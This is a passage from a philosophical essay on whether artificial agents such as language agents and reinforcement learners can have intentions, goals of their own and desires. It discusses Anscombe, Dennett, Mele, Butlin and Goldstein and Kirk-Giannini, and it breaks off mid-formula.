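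Anscombe gave the senses only a supporting role. A man can write with his eyes shut. Opening them helps him write more neatly and keep to the paper, but he doesn't need them for the essential task of writing these particular words. Her critics point out that he still feels the pen and the paper, and it is doubtful whether he could write if he felt nothing. By her own definition, touch can be a source of observation as much as sight.

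Adrian Haddock proposed in 2024 that knowledge of one's own action is a single piece of knowledge with two sides. Ruth knows herself without observation and knows the bell by observation. She perceives the bell as someone who is ringing it, rather than adding one fact to the other. Li thinks Haddock never properly explained what holds the two sides together, and draws on Sartre, who held that awareness of any object includes awareness of oneself, though not as a further object. Li concludes that observation is part of practical knowledge and not merely an aid to it.

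What a person needs in order to act is different from how she knows what she is doing. The writer may need to feel the pen in order to write, but he doesn't infer from the feeling that he is writing to his sister. If the pen has run dry, though, he can find out only by looking that there are no words on the page. Li and Haddock are therefore right that knowledge of success usually depends on the senses. But Tom depends on observation for something more basic. Without it he would have no idea what he was doing, which is why his ringing isn't intentional.

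### What practical knowledge would require of a machine

An artificial agent could therefore use cameras, test results and error messages freely, but it could not find out what it is doing in the way that Tom does. The language agent that looks at trains after an airline cancels a flight can say why it is doing so. It might be inferring the explanation that best fits the record of its actions, in which case another model with the same record could do equally well. Or its answer might draw on whatever made it turn to trains. Experiments on whether models can report their own internal states are relevant to which of these is happening.

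The agent's written plan complicates the case because one transcript can serve as both the shopper's list and the detective's. When the agent writes "next, check the trains" and then checks them because it wrote this, the sentence guides its action rather than reporting something that has already happened. Anscombe's idea suggests a test of how the agent treats its plan. Suppose the plan is to book a train for Tuesday, and the agent books one for Wednesday by mistake. If it changes the booking, it is treating the plan as something its actions should match. If it changes the plan to Wednesday, with no reason to prefer that day, it is only keeping a record. A simple program could pass this test by comparing two dates, so passing would not prove that the agent has practical knowledge, but an agent that regularly failed would have a weak claim to it.

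Zhang and Varshney think that no AI system could meet the requirement, because reasons belong to a practice in which people explain themselves to one another and recognise each other as conscious. They regard a machine's explanations, however convincing, as simulations of giving reasons. People do learn to give reasons from others, much as Baker thought they learn to use "I". But Zhang and Varshney's argument excludes machines because it assumes that they are not conscious. Anscombe's question is whether the agent knows what it is doing and why, and a machine that did know would have an answer, whether or not it was conscious.

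## The argument that goals set from outside cannot ground intentions

Robbie, the robot that Cappelen and Dever imagined, lifts a book onto a table because his engineers gave him a map that shows it there. Someone might agree that he can do this without any thought of himself, and still feel that only the engineers want the book on the table. Many people feel the same about chatbots and delivery robots, since somebody else decided what these systems are for. We can turn the feeling into an argument:

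1. An agent that intends something has privileged access to its ends, meaning a way of knowing them that outside observers do not have, and it has control over them.
2. If designers or users set a system's goals, the system has neither privileged access to those goals nor control over them.
3. Designers or users set the goals of every artificial system built so far.
4. Therefore, no artificial system built so far has intentions of its own.

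The premise about access and control fits ordinary cases well. A woman who intends to learn the cello can say so without studying her own behaviour, and she can give up the intention if she finds she hates practising. A delivery robot seems different in both respects. Its engineers can read its goal in a file, and it will keep delivering parcels until they change the file.

People often confuse this conclusion with two weaker claims. The first is that a machine is not morally responsible for what it does, which could be true even if it has intentions. A three-year-old who hides her father's keys to stop him going to work intends to hide them, though nobody would blame her for the meeting he misses. The second is that a machine's agency is derived: it has agency only because its makers or users have purposes for it. Whether this rules out intentions depends on what "derived" means.

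### Original and derived

Philosophers first applied the distinction to intentionality, or aboutness. An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people write and read it. John Searle and Jerry Fodor held that everything people make depends on people for its intentionality in this way, and that only minds have *original* intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone's use of them.

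Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, explained the derived kind with a vending machine built to accept American quarters. When a coin of the right size and weight goes in, the machine enters a state that its owners treat as meaning "this is a quarter". If a metal slug produces the same state, the machine has made a mistake. Suppose a soft-drink company takes the machine to Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins were struck from the same metal blanks and work just as well. The company adopts it to detect those coins, so an American quarter now counts as a slug. The same state now means "this is a quarter-balboa", although nothing inside the machine has changed.

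This suggests a test for goals. We change what the makers or users want, leave the machine as it is, and ask whether its goal has changed. The vending machine's goal has changed. But suppose a company runs a language agent that books travel, and the managers privately decide to keep it only as a demonstration for investors, no longer caring whether anyone reaches a conference. When an airline cancels a flight, the agent will still look for trains until it has a ticket. The managers' old purposes explain how the agent came to pursue this goal, but it no longer needs those purposes to pursue it.

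The agent's agency is therefore derived in the sense that people's purposes brought it about, but there is more to it than those purposes. Searle would object that the agent's symbols are about trains only because of how people use the word "train". He may be right, but that is an objection to the idea that the agent has any thoughts about trains, and it would apply even if nobody had given the agent a goal.

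### Tools, sub-goals and programmed characters

Rehak (2025) defends the strong conclusion in *AI Narrative Breakdown*. Rehak holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. AI systems, Rehak argues, get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically. A chatbot's answers vary because its developers chose to build in randomness. If a system fails to serve its purpose, its makers adjust it, as they would any other tool. Rehak worries that talk of AI agents distracts from the companies and authorities that deploy these systems for their own ends.

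That worry is reasonable, but the claim that machines are not responsible is enough to answer it. The other considerations don't separate machines from people very well. Human decisions may be deterministic too, and teachers adjust their pupils. Othello-GPT carried a readable record of the board, which counts against the view that such systems have no internal representation. The remaining point is that the goals come from outside, but a further argument is needed to show that such a goal can't become the system's own.

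Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), describes software that monitors people's mental health. When information about a user is ambiguous, the software overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the user to get help. The program's workings don't fully explain this caution, because we also need to know that the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. The software might set its own goals, but these would be sub-goals that serve the designers' aim. Popa grants such systems a minimal form of agency, on Barandiaran and colleagues' account, but holds that the goals belong to the people who designed and approved them. Animals are different because their goals of survival and reproduction come from biology. If engineers built artificial organisms that could breed, the organisms would breed because doing so served a research project.

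Sheepdogs are a problem for this view. Shepherds bred collies for generations to gather sheep, and a particular collie may exist only because a farmer wanted one. Any full explanation of its herding has to mention human purposes, just as an explanation of the software's caution does. But the dog itself wants to herd, and it will try to herd ducks or children when no farmer is around. Popa could correctly point out that the dog also wants food and safety, which no breeder gave it, but that doesn't make the herding any less the dog's own.

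In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä observe that most roboticists and many philosophers already allow robots beliefs, desires and intentions. For the sake of argument, they also grant robots consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own values. They conclude that such robots would still not be autonomous or responsible, because engineers gave them their character. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they add that a robot could not be even partly responsible as a member of a team that included people. These claims are weaker than the claim that goals set from outside cannot ground intentions. Hakli and Mäkelä also give the most developed explanation of why the origin of a goal should matter, which is that programming resembles manipulation.

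### Where a goal came from and what has become of it

The premise that links outside goals to a lack of access and control relies on where a goal came from to show whether the agent has access to it and control over it now, but a goal's origin often doesn't show this. A boy takes up the violin because his grandmother insists. Thirty years later he plays in a quartet, knows that he wants to, and could stop if he chose. Another man has a craving that nobody set for him, and he can neither explain it nor get rid of it.

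No designer or user set the CoinRun agent's goal of reaching the end of the level, so the premise that people set the goals of every artificial system is false as it stands. But the agent had no more control over this accidental goal than it would have had over one its designers chose.

Users and designers set goals in different ways. A language model reads a user's request and may refuse it, as GPT-4 did in the test about explosives. This is more like asking a colleague for a favour than setting a thermostat. A colleague who agrees to post a letter intends to post it, even though someone else had the idea. But developers trained GPT-4 to refuse such requests, so critics of machine intentions have a stronger argument if they focus on what designers build in.

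The critic could also say that a goal from outside becomes an agent's own only when the agent endorses it, as Harry Frankfurt thought about desires. But an agent endorses a goal it already has, so this objection is no longer about where the goal came from.

### Dennett's survival machine

Dennett asks his readers to imagine that they want to see the twenty-fifth century, and that the only way to live that long is to sleep in a hibernation capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for more than four hundred years. A fixed building is risky, because someone might decide to put a motorway through it. The better plan is to build a giant robot that carries the capsule about. Nobody will be awake to steer the robot, so it must find energy, anticipate dangers and make its own plans. It should also be able to judge when to cooperate with other sleepers' robots, which may compete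 with it for fuel and water. It will derive secondary goals from its main goal of keeping the sleeper alive, and some of these may take a century to achieve. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission for some other cause.

On Searle and Fodor's view, this robot only seems to decide and plan, because its purposes come from the sleeper. Dennett answers that people are in the same position. He borrows Richard Dawkins's idea that living bodies are "survival machines", which exist because they helped genes get copied. People care about food, safety and their children largely because ancestors who cared about these things left more descendants. If the robot's goals were unreal because they first served someone else's interests, ours would be unreal too. We can also turn against the purpose that produced us. A woman who uses contraception all her life and leaves her money to a donkey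 sanctuary knows what she wants, even though it does nothing to get her genes copied.

The obvious reply is that genes don't want anything and natural selection has no plans. Dennett admits that nobody foresaw us in the way an engineer foresaw what the robot would be for. He was still puzzled that so many philosophers dismissed the comparison as too radical, and pointed out in his *Postscript, 1994* that the biology behind it is not controversial. But a critic can accept the biology and still deny that natural selection set anyone a goal in the way an engineer does.

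It is hard to see, though, why an engineer's foresight should affect whether the creature has intentions. Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who assembles a fertilised human egg atom by atom. She does so because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie has an ordinary childhood and thinks carefully before he does it. Philosophers disagree about whether he is responsible. But suppose an identical egg had formed by chance and grown into a man with the same thoughts and life. It would be very strange to say that this man intends what he does and Ernie doesn't.

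The survival machine also casts doubt on the idea of privileged access. The robot would need to monitor its own states to do its job, and Dennett thinks its reports about them would probably be the best evidence anyone could easily get. He also concludes that if we are artefacts of natural selection, then what our thoughts mean depends partly on our history and surroundings, as it did for the vending machine in Panama, and we have no special authority about what they mean. Someone who accepts this can still say that people usually know what they are about to do in a way that others don't. But they can't say that machines fall short of people by lacking perfect access to their own minds, because people lack it too.

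So a system doesn't lack goals just because they came from outside. But Dennett's story can't show that any existing machine has intentions, because he gave his robot abilities that critics say real machines lack, such as knowing a good deal about its own states and being able to abandon its mission.

### Ann, Beth and the dean

Critics can answer Dennett by conceding that everyone's goals come from outside, but arguing that it matters how people acquire them. Hakli and Mäkelä take this answer from Mele, along with his story of two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she has decided that many things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he fails to persuade her, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann. He then has brainwashers install the same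 values in Beth and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works Ann's hours and enjoys them. If she examines her new values, she approves of them, just as Ann approves of hers.

Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. The brainwashing *bypassed* Beth's capacities for controlling her own mind, because the new values were never subject to her judgement. They are also *practically unsheddable*: nothing in her psychology would let her bring about the conditions for losing them. On Mele's account, a value that someone is compelled to have in this way is not authentically hers, unless she arranged the compulsion herself. This exception would cover a smoker who paid a hypnotist to make him hate cigarettes.

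Hakli and Mäkelä think that programming a robot resembles what the dean did more than it resembles growing up. They expect the objection that genes and upbringing program people too, and reply that autonomy depends on what kind of outside influence there is, not on whether there is any. They describe a boy who takes on the values of his tyrannical soldier father and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing he grows uneasy, questions everything he has believed, and ends up a peace activist. They doubt that we can even imagine a robot doing the same.

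Gudmunsen disputes the comparison in the thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*. The thesis starts from the difficulty that Ann and Beth are now alike in every relevant way, so anyone who treats them differently needs to say what in their histories matters. Gudmunsen proposes that a person lacks autonomy over an action if its *causal source* is something another agent did. The causal source is the earlier factor with the most stable connection to the action, meaning that the action would still have followed had other things been different. On this view the dean is the source of Beth's long hours. Designers are usually the source of what their machines do, but not if they let an evolutionary process shape the machines' behaviour in ways they had not chosen. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) goes further, arguing that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories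 of responsibility, though some theories make responsible agents harder to design.

Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right, Beth still has intentions. The morning after the brainwashing she plans a chapter, refuses an invitation to lunch so that she can finish it, and can say why she refused. Mele asks whether these intentional actions are *hers* in the sense that matters for praise and blame, which presupposes that she acts intentionally. A manipulation argument can therefore support the claim that machines are not responsible, but it can't show that implanted goals prevent a system from intending anything.

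### Whether training bypasses capacities or forms them

The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities to reflect on values and resist them. An untrained neural network has no such capacities, because it is a set of more or less random numbers. Its first training looks more like a child's early upbringing than like brainwashing, since parents also shape what a child cares about before she can have any opinion on the matter.

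Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values, meaning values she can't give up. There was nothing in her for the devil to bypass, but Mele still counts the values as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots. They argue that a robot that learns is in the same position, because it needs a programmed objective before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a numerical reward after each action and changes its behaviour to get more. Hakli and Mäkelä treat the rule that assigns the reward as something the robot wants and can't stop wanting.

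One weakness of this argument is that it seems to apply to some human values too. Hakli and Mäkelä note that, for Mele, a compelled value need not come from an agent. A person's aversion to pain then seems to be compelled, since she had it before she could control her mental life, didn't arrange to have it, and can't get rid of it. Hakli and Mäkelä can reply that people manage to revise a great many of their other values, as the mercenary did. But then the important difference between people and robots is what they can change now, rather than how they got their values.

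The other weakness is that a reward is not the same as a goal. During training, the engineers' software uses the reward to adjust the agent. The reward may play no part afterwards, and the agent may come to pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did. Similarly, traits that helped our ancestors reproduce tended to survive, but most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible.

Fred Dretske thought that an artefact could acquire original intentionality through learning, though he told Dennett that it could not have it at the moment of its creation. On Dretske's theory, a bird that learns to eat red pellets has an inner state that correlates with red pellets, and that state comes to control its pecking *because* of this correlation. From then on the state helps guide the bird's own behaviour and is not merely a sign for someone else to read. Fodor objected that this requires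 a sharp line between the period when the state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be wrong, and that nothing marks where the first period ends.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets this difficulty aside and argues instead that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, learned to answer "panda" when its internal activity matched a pattern associated with pictures of pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. During training, it received the correct label after each photograph and adjusted itself accordingly, but its answer had no effect on which photograph came next.

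In reinforcement learning, what the system does affects what it faces next, and nobody tells it the right answer. It has to find out which actions are worth taking for the sake of what they lead to. One common method keeps an estimate, *Q*, of how much reward will eventually follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

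where *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a system plays a simple game in which it can either take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or pick up a key, which is worth 0 points but opens a chest worth 10. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects half of each error. The first time it picks up the key, the error is 0 and nothing changes. It then opens the chest, the error is 10, and its estimate for opening the chest rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for the key rises to 2.25. Its estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so it now prefers the key, and it does so because the key lets it open the chest.

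Butlin argues that a system gets goals from a history of learning by reinforcement, because its actions then persist for what they contribute to reward over a whole stretch of activity. The heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts survived by doing so, but it has no goals. So two systems could behave identically even though only one has goals. Engineers could train a second program to copy the game player's moves from a list of correct answers, and on Butlin's view the copy would not be an agent. He also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by accident in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. That is difficult to believe, because the replica would immediately do things that seem purposeful, such as climbing out of the swamp. This suggests that a history of learning may explain how systems usually come to have goals, but not what it is to have them.

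The designers choose the reward in both Butlin's account and Hakli and Mäkelä's. Hakli and Mäkelä infer that the robot is not autonomous, while Butlin infers that the goals belong to the whole system and not just to its designers. Both inferences could be right, because a system can have a goal without being responsible for having it. Butlin adds that having a goal in his sense is not the same as having one in mind.

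In 2022 Butlin argued that language models trained only to predict the next word were not agents, because their outputs during that training never affected their later inputs. He noted that developers had begun to fine-tune some models by reinforcement learning. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language agents on tasks with many steps, which is much closer to what he requires for agency.

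The comparison with Beth is relevant again in later training. A finished model may have fairly steady tendencies and some ability to weigh reasons. If its developers then alter its numbers to give it different priorities, they seem to bypass these capacities, because they offer it no reasons for the change. But developers can also train a model by having it work through arguments about how to behave, which does use its existing capacities. Whether training bypasses capacities or forms them therefore depends on the stage of training and the method.

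### Whether people control their own intentions

The argument also assumes that people have the control that machines are supposed to lack. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, gives a reason to doubt this. In his thought experiment, an eccentric billionaire shows you a toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if a reliable brain scanner finds that, at midnight tonight, you *intend* to drink it tomorrow afternoon. The money will be in your account by morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind once you have it. You may not have yourself hypnotised or hire someone to hurt you if you don't drink.

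You know that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking the toxin can't affect which, so you will have every reason not to drink it. Since you know this tonight, you can't settle on drinking it, however much you would like to. You can say "I will drink it" and imagine drinking it without intending to.

You have an excellent reason to *intend* to drink the toxin but no reason to *drink* it, and most philosophers think that intentions depend on reasons to act. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, you can't form the intention by deliberating because you believe that tomorrow you will have no motive that could explain your drinking it intentionally. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen thought you could form the intention. They argued, in different ways, that if a plan is worth adopting as a whole, it can be rational to carry out the unpleasant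 part when it comes. Mele (1996) criticises both of them in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele explains that if someone could form the intention for the sake of the money and then drink with no reason to drink, philosophers could no longer define an intentional action as one that the agent does for a reason.

People can't form intentions at will, the way they can raise an arm. Someone who wants you to intend to drink a toxin has to give you a reason to drink it, such as that it also cures migraines. Final goals are, if anything, harder to change at will. A mother could not stop caring by midnight whether her son is well, even for a million dollars. If having intentions required this kind of control over one's intentions or goals, nobody would have any.

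The puzzle also shows that more control over one's goals isn't always better evidence of having intentions. Imagine a robot that can write anything in its own list of intentions. It could enter "drink the toxin" just before midnight and delete the entry once the money arrived. No person has that kind of power over her intentions, and the robot's having it should make us doubt that the list contains intentions, because an entry the robot plans to delete before acting on it hasn't settled what the robot will do.

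People control their intentions to the extent that they can form, keep and drop them in response to reasons. Unlike a thermostat, some machines already show a little of this control over their instrumental goals. If a language agent stops looking for trains when the user writes that the conference is off, it has dropped a goal because that goal no longer serves a purpose.

### The version that survives

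Once we remove the claims about where goals come from and the demand for control at will, the argument is this:

1. An agent that intends something has some access to its ends that outside observers lack, and it can revise those ends in response to reasons.
2. A given system has no such access to its ends, or cannot revise them in response to reasons.
3. Therefore, that system has no intentions in the full sense.

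The opening premise is still a philosophical claim, and people can reasonably reject it. Bratman's theory doesn't require special access, and an interpretationist would ask only whether the system's behaviour fits the intention. If the premise requires an agent to be able to revise its final goals, then a sheepdog that can't help wanting to herd has no intention of getting behind the flock, and very young children may have no intentions either, which few people would accept. If the premise requires only that an agent can revise its instrumental goals, it is more believable, but a language agent is also more likely to satisfy it.

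The premise about the given system is empirical. The engineers who wrote a delivery robot's goal into a file know that goal at least as well as the robot does. But nobody wrote a trained language model's goals into a file, so having trained it doesn't tell its developers what its goals are, or whether the model can report them any better than an outsider could. They may need experiments to find out.

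## The view that intention requires feeling

An agent could know its goals, revise them for good reasons, and still not care whether it achieved any of them. If a language agent fails to find a train, its user misses a conference, but nothing obviously goes badly for the agent. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that such an agent has no intentions. They argue that a goal matters to a creature only if things can go well or badly for it, and that the creature registers how things are going by feeling. On their view, a system without feeling may act toward a goal, but it doesn't *want* to achieve it. Since anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, a system that wants nothing can't intend anything either.

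### Having something to lose

Enactivists, who explain minds by the activity of living things, often start with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar counts as food only because the bacterium must keep taking in energy and rebuilding its own parts, or it will die. Hans Jonas, Francisco Varela and Ezequiel Di Paolo all traced purpose to this precarious existence, and Varela and Humberto Maturana called the self-rebuilding *autopoiesis*. The bacterium's movements can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from its own need to stay alive. A thermostat has no such standard, because how long it lasts hardly depends on whether it keeps the house warm.

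Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, apply a similar idea to robots. They point out that AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. Living things have a goal of their own, which is to keep their internal conditions within the limits that life requires (homeostasis). Feelings such as hunger and pain are mental expressions of how well this is going, and they guide what the creature does next.

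A robot whose owners keep it charged and repaired does not need such signals. Man and Damasio therefore propose building robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin and connect it with what it sees and hears. They predict that such a robot's basic goals "would be organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed", according to their paper as quoted in Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*. They think such a machine might come to care about what it does.

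The machine's body need not resemble an animal's. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) suggests that a flat battery, a damaged sensor or an irreversible failure at a task could give a machine something to lose. These conditions would have to control what the machine does, and not merely be described in its input, as when a chatbot's prompt begins with "your battery is low".

Dennett moved towards this view late in his career. *Desire homuncularism*, a proposal that builds on his later work and on Terrence Deacon's, holds that a system really cares about something only if its parts have simpler cares of their own. A club's aims come from what its members want, so they may change when new members join, whereas a company that replaces an employee still seeks profit. The club is also harder to fool, because someone would have to deceive its members one by one, while a pure profit-seeker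 could be satisfied by an altered spreadsheet. By this standard AlphaGo, and perhaps today's language models, are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", in Keith Frankish's phrase.

These arguments make a good case that living things have goals of their own, but they are weaker on feeling. A bacterium has as much to lose as any living thing, yet few people think it feels hungry, so having something to lose doesn't guarantee feeling. People also want things that don't affect their survival, such as for a donkey sanctuary to flourish after they die. An enactivist can reply that feelings evolved to keep bodies alive and later became attached to other things. But if a feeling about donkeys is enough for wanting, it isn't clear why a machine would need a vulnerable body, except to acquire feelings.

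### Three claims about feeling

People who say that intention requires feeling may mean that feelings cause intentions, that a feeling is part of every intention, or that only sentient beings (those able to feel pleasure or distress) can have intentions. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

The claim that intentions must come from feelings has the best support. Damasio described a patient with damage to the front of his brain, which had left his intelligence intact but flattened his emotions. When Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment, the patient spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each. People seem to normally rely on feeling to stop deliberating and decide. But when Damasio finally told him to come on the second date, the patient agreed at once. He apparently formed an intention as soon as someone else had chosen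 for him, so the case doesn't show that an intention must come from a feeling.

The claim that every intention includes a feeling is harder to believe. Nora may intend for weeks to renew her passport without feeling anything about it, and she still has that intention while she is asleep. A defender could say that the intention includes a *disposition* to feel, so that Nora would be annoyed to find the passport office closed. That is often true, but people also intend to carry out dull duties and wouldn't much mind if something prevented them.

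Nora and Damasio's patient can both feel, so neither is a counterexample to the claim that only sentient beings can have intentions. David Chalmers imagines an agent that could be one, a *Vulcan*, who is conscious but never feels pleasure, pain or any emotion, and who might still want to advance science or help the people around her. If Vulcans are possible and can plan their research, sentience is not necessary for intention. Someone who thinks that wanting depends on feeling will answer that a Vulcan would only move towards scientific results without wanting them. The two sides have different theories of what wanting is, so they are likely to disagree about machines for the same reason.

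### Desire as disposition and desire as reward

According to a widely held theory, a desire is a disposition to act, and feeling plays no part in it. Galen Strawson objected with a story about the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who hope for sunshine and are disappointed by rain, but have no disposition to do anything about either. If they want the sun to shine, wanting can't be a disposition to act. The story supports a *hedonic* theory, on which to want something is to be disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be so. It gives less support to the view that intention requires feeling, since the Weather Watchers have feelings but never intend anything.

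Timothy Schroeder rejected both theories in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). He noticed that desires typically move people to act, affect how they feel, and determine what they learn from, but he thought that only the last of these makes something a desire. Suppose that Nora gets her tea. Her brain represents that she has it, and this representation helps produce a signal that strengthens whatever habits of thought and action led up to it. Tea is a reward for her in this sense, and on Schroeder's theory, wanting tea consists in tea being such a reward. Her pleasure and her trips to the kettle are normal effects of the desire.

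These theories disagree about systems trained by reinforcement. On the dispositional theory, the CoinRun agent wanted to reach the end of the level, not to get the coin that its training had rewarded. On Schroeder's theory, the end of the level is a poor candidate for what the agent wanted, because reaching it was never what earned the reward. The coin is a better candidate, but Schroeder requires a creature's own representations to drive its learning. Here the engineers' software detected that the agent had the coin and adjusted the agent, so the agent may have wanted nothing.

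Schroeder's theory also implies, surprisingly, that most released language models have no desires, however persistently they pursue a task. Developers usually stop adjusting a model's numbers before they release it, so the model no longer treats anything as a reward. Yet a person who lost the capacity to learn from rewards for an afternoon would presumably still have desires. Schroeder could reply that the person would still have a reward system, though an idle one, while the model no longer has its training software. But then reconnecting that software without switching it on would give the model desires without changing its behavior, which would be odd. The dispositional theory avoids this result, but it attributes desires to some very simple systems.

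On the hedonic theory, a system's rewards and behaviour are irrelevant unless it enjoys something. The fact that a reward is negative doesn't show that the system feels pain. Suppose that a system makes a single choice, and its engineers give it 1 for success and 0 for failure. If they give it 0 and −1 instead, the difference between the outcomes is the same, so the system should learn to make the same choice, even though its rewards are now zero or negative rather than zero or positive.

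### Language agents with desires

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents have desires on nearly every theory of desire except the hedonic one. Their main example is a set of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent has a written description of its life and goals and a file of memories. A language model reads the relevant parts and writes a plan for the day.

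One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited people around town, asked what activities they would like, and planned accordingly. Dispositionalists can say that it wanted the party because it tended to do what would make the party a success if its beliefs were true. Interpretationists can say that nothing but this desire connects its many conversations. Many representationalists accept Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs and desires are inner states that have meaning, cause behaviour and roughly follow the generalisations of everyday psychology. The sentences in the agent's files have meaning and affect what it does, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that its language of thought is English.

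Language agents may not have desires if a desire must play exactly the role that scientists find it playing in human brains. Eric Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have conscious experiences in his account of belief, so on his view an unconscious agent that met the other conditions would be a borderline case.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the hedonic theory may have the order backwards in claiming that creatures must feel pleasure before they can want anything. Soaking in a hot bath and finishing a crossword feel very different, and many philosophers think both are pleasant only because the person wants the experience she is having. If they are right, wanting explains pleasure. Schroeder similarly held that pleasure represents an overall gain in satisfied desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a designer could add something similar to a language agent by having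 it assess after each action how far it had advanced its goals.

The weak point is that the Smallville agent's desire does little beyond producing plans. If nobody had come to the party, a person who wanted to hold it would probably have been upset, wondered what went wrong, and found it hard to think about anything else. The agent would have recorded the empty room in its memory and, unless its model generated an expression of disappointment, gone on to the next plan. This difference helps explain why people who accept everything Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say about the agent's behaviour may still feel that it didn't really want a party. It doesn't refute the dispositional theory, which doesn't require distress.

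### Genuine desires

Chris Heathwood has made this complaint precise, though about welfare rather than machines. Many philosophers think a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he doesn't want to hear anything. Turning on radios doesn't seem to improve his life. Heathwood concludes that wanting has two senses. The man wants to turn on the radios in the sense that he is disposed to try, but he isn't *genuinely attracted* to doing so, and Heathwood thinks only genuine attraction counts towards welfare.

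If genuine attraction is a feeling, language agents that feel nothing have no welfare of this kind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that genuine attraction may depend on how a disposition arises. A language agent might be genuinely attracted to an action if it has reasoned that the action serves its basic goals, but not if an abnormal process, like an addictive drug, produced the disposition. This doesn't fully deal with Quinn's man, who could reason carefully about where to find more radios. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* finds that several existing accounts fit our judgements about such cases badly. It offers two new accounts, both of which suggest that AI systems can have genuine desires if they can have desires at all.

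Another way to exclude machines is to say that a being without consciousness has no welfare, whatever it wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, and then give it one unchanging experience of a plain white field. It would be strange if this made its achievements and satisfied desires start to count toward its welfare. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, also argues that some beings without any capacity for consciousness have welfare, if satisfying desires is good for whoever has them. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that sentience should remain a requirement.

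Whoever is right about welfare, intention seems to require less. Quinn's man *intends* to turn on the radio. He crosses the room to do it, moves a chair out of the way, and could say what he is doing. The claim that everyone who intends to do something wants to do it is true only in a thin sense of "want", which also covers a man who goes to a funeral out of duty. The argument that a system without feeling can't intend anything therefore depends on using "want" in two senses. The word means genuine attraction in the premise that wanting requires feeling, but has the thin sense in the premise that intending requires wanting.

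### Machines with something like emotion

Some AI researchers have approached emotion by asking what an agent with many goals and little time would need. Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and AI researcher, argued with Monica Croucher in 1981 that intelligent robots would have emotions even if no one tried to give them any. A robot in a changing world keeps acquiring new motives while it is busy with old ones. It needs a filter that protects its current thinking from interruption but lets urgent motives through. Sloman called a motive's power to get through the filter its *insistence*.

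Sloman's later designs had three layers that run at the same time. A reactive layer responds immediately to what the senses detect. A deliberative layer represents possible futures and compares plans. A *meta-management* layer monitors and redirects the agent's own thinking. A fast alarm system can interrupt all three. Sloman matched different emotions to the layers. A loud bang startles a creature through the reactive layer. Apprehension needs the deliberative layer, since it concerns something that hasn't happened yet. In grief, meta-management loses control because thoughts of the dead person keep breaking in. A creature without that layer could not lose control in this way.

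Sloman also argued that Damasio's patients don't show that intelligence needs emotion. An overloaded computer may "thrash", spending nearly all its time switching between tasks, but that doesn't mean a useful computer needs a mechanism for thrashing. Emotions might similarly be a by-product of the mechanisms that manage competing motives. Damage to those mechanisms would then impair both emotion and decision-making, even if neither depended on the other.

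Other designers modelled emotion on the needs of a body. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) describes an early system by Sandra Gadanho and John Hallam whose internal variables included hunger, pain and restlessness. Collisions increased the agent's pain and produced "fear", but "fear" arose less readily when the agent was hungry or restless. This makes functional sense, because a starving animal may have to take risks to find food.

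Mikeda and Goertzel adapted the idea to agents that only converse. In Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, the needs include competence, reducing uncertainty and staying on good terms with the user. The strength of the urge to meet a need is

*u* = ω × φ(*t* − *n*),

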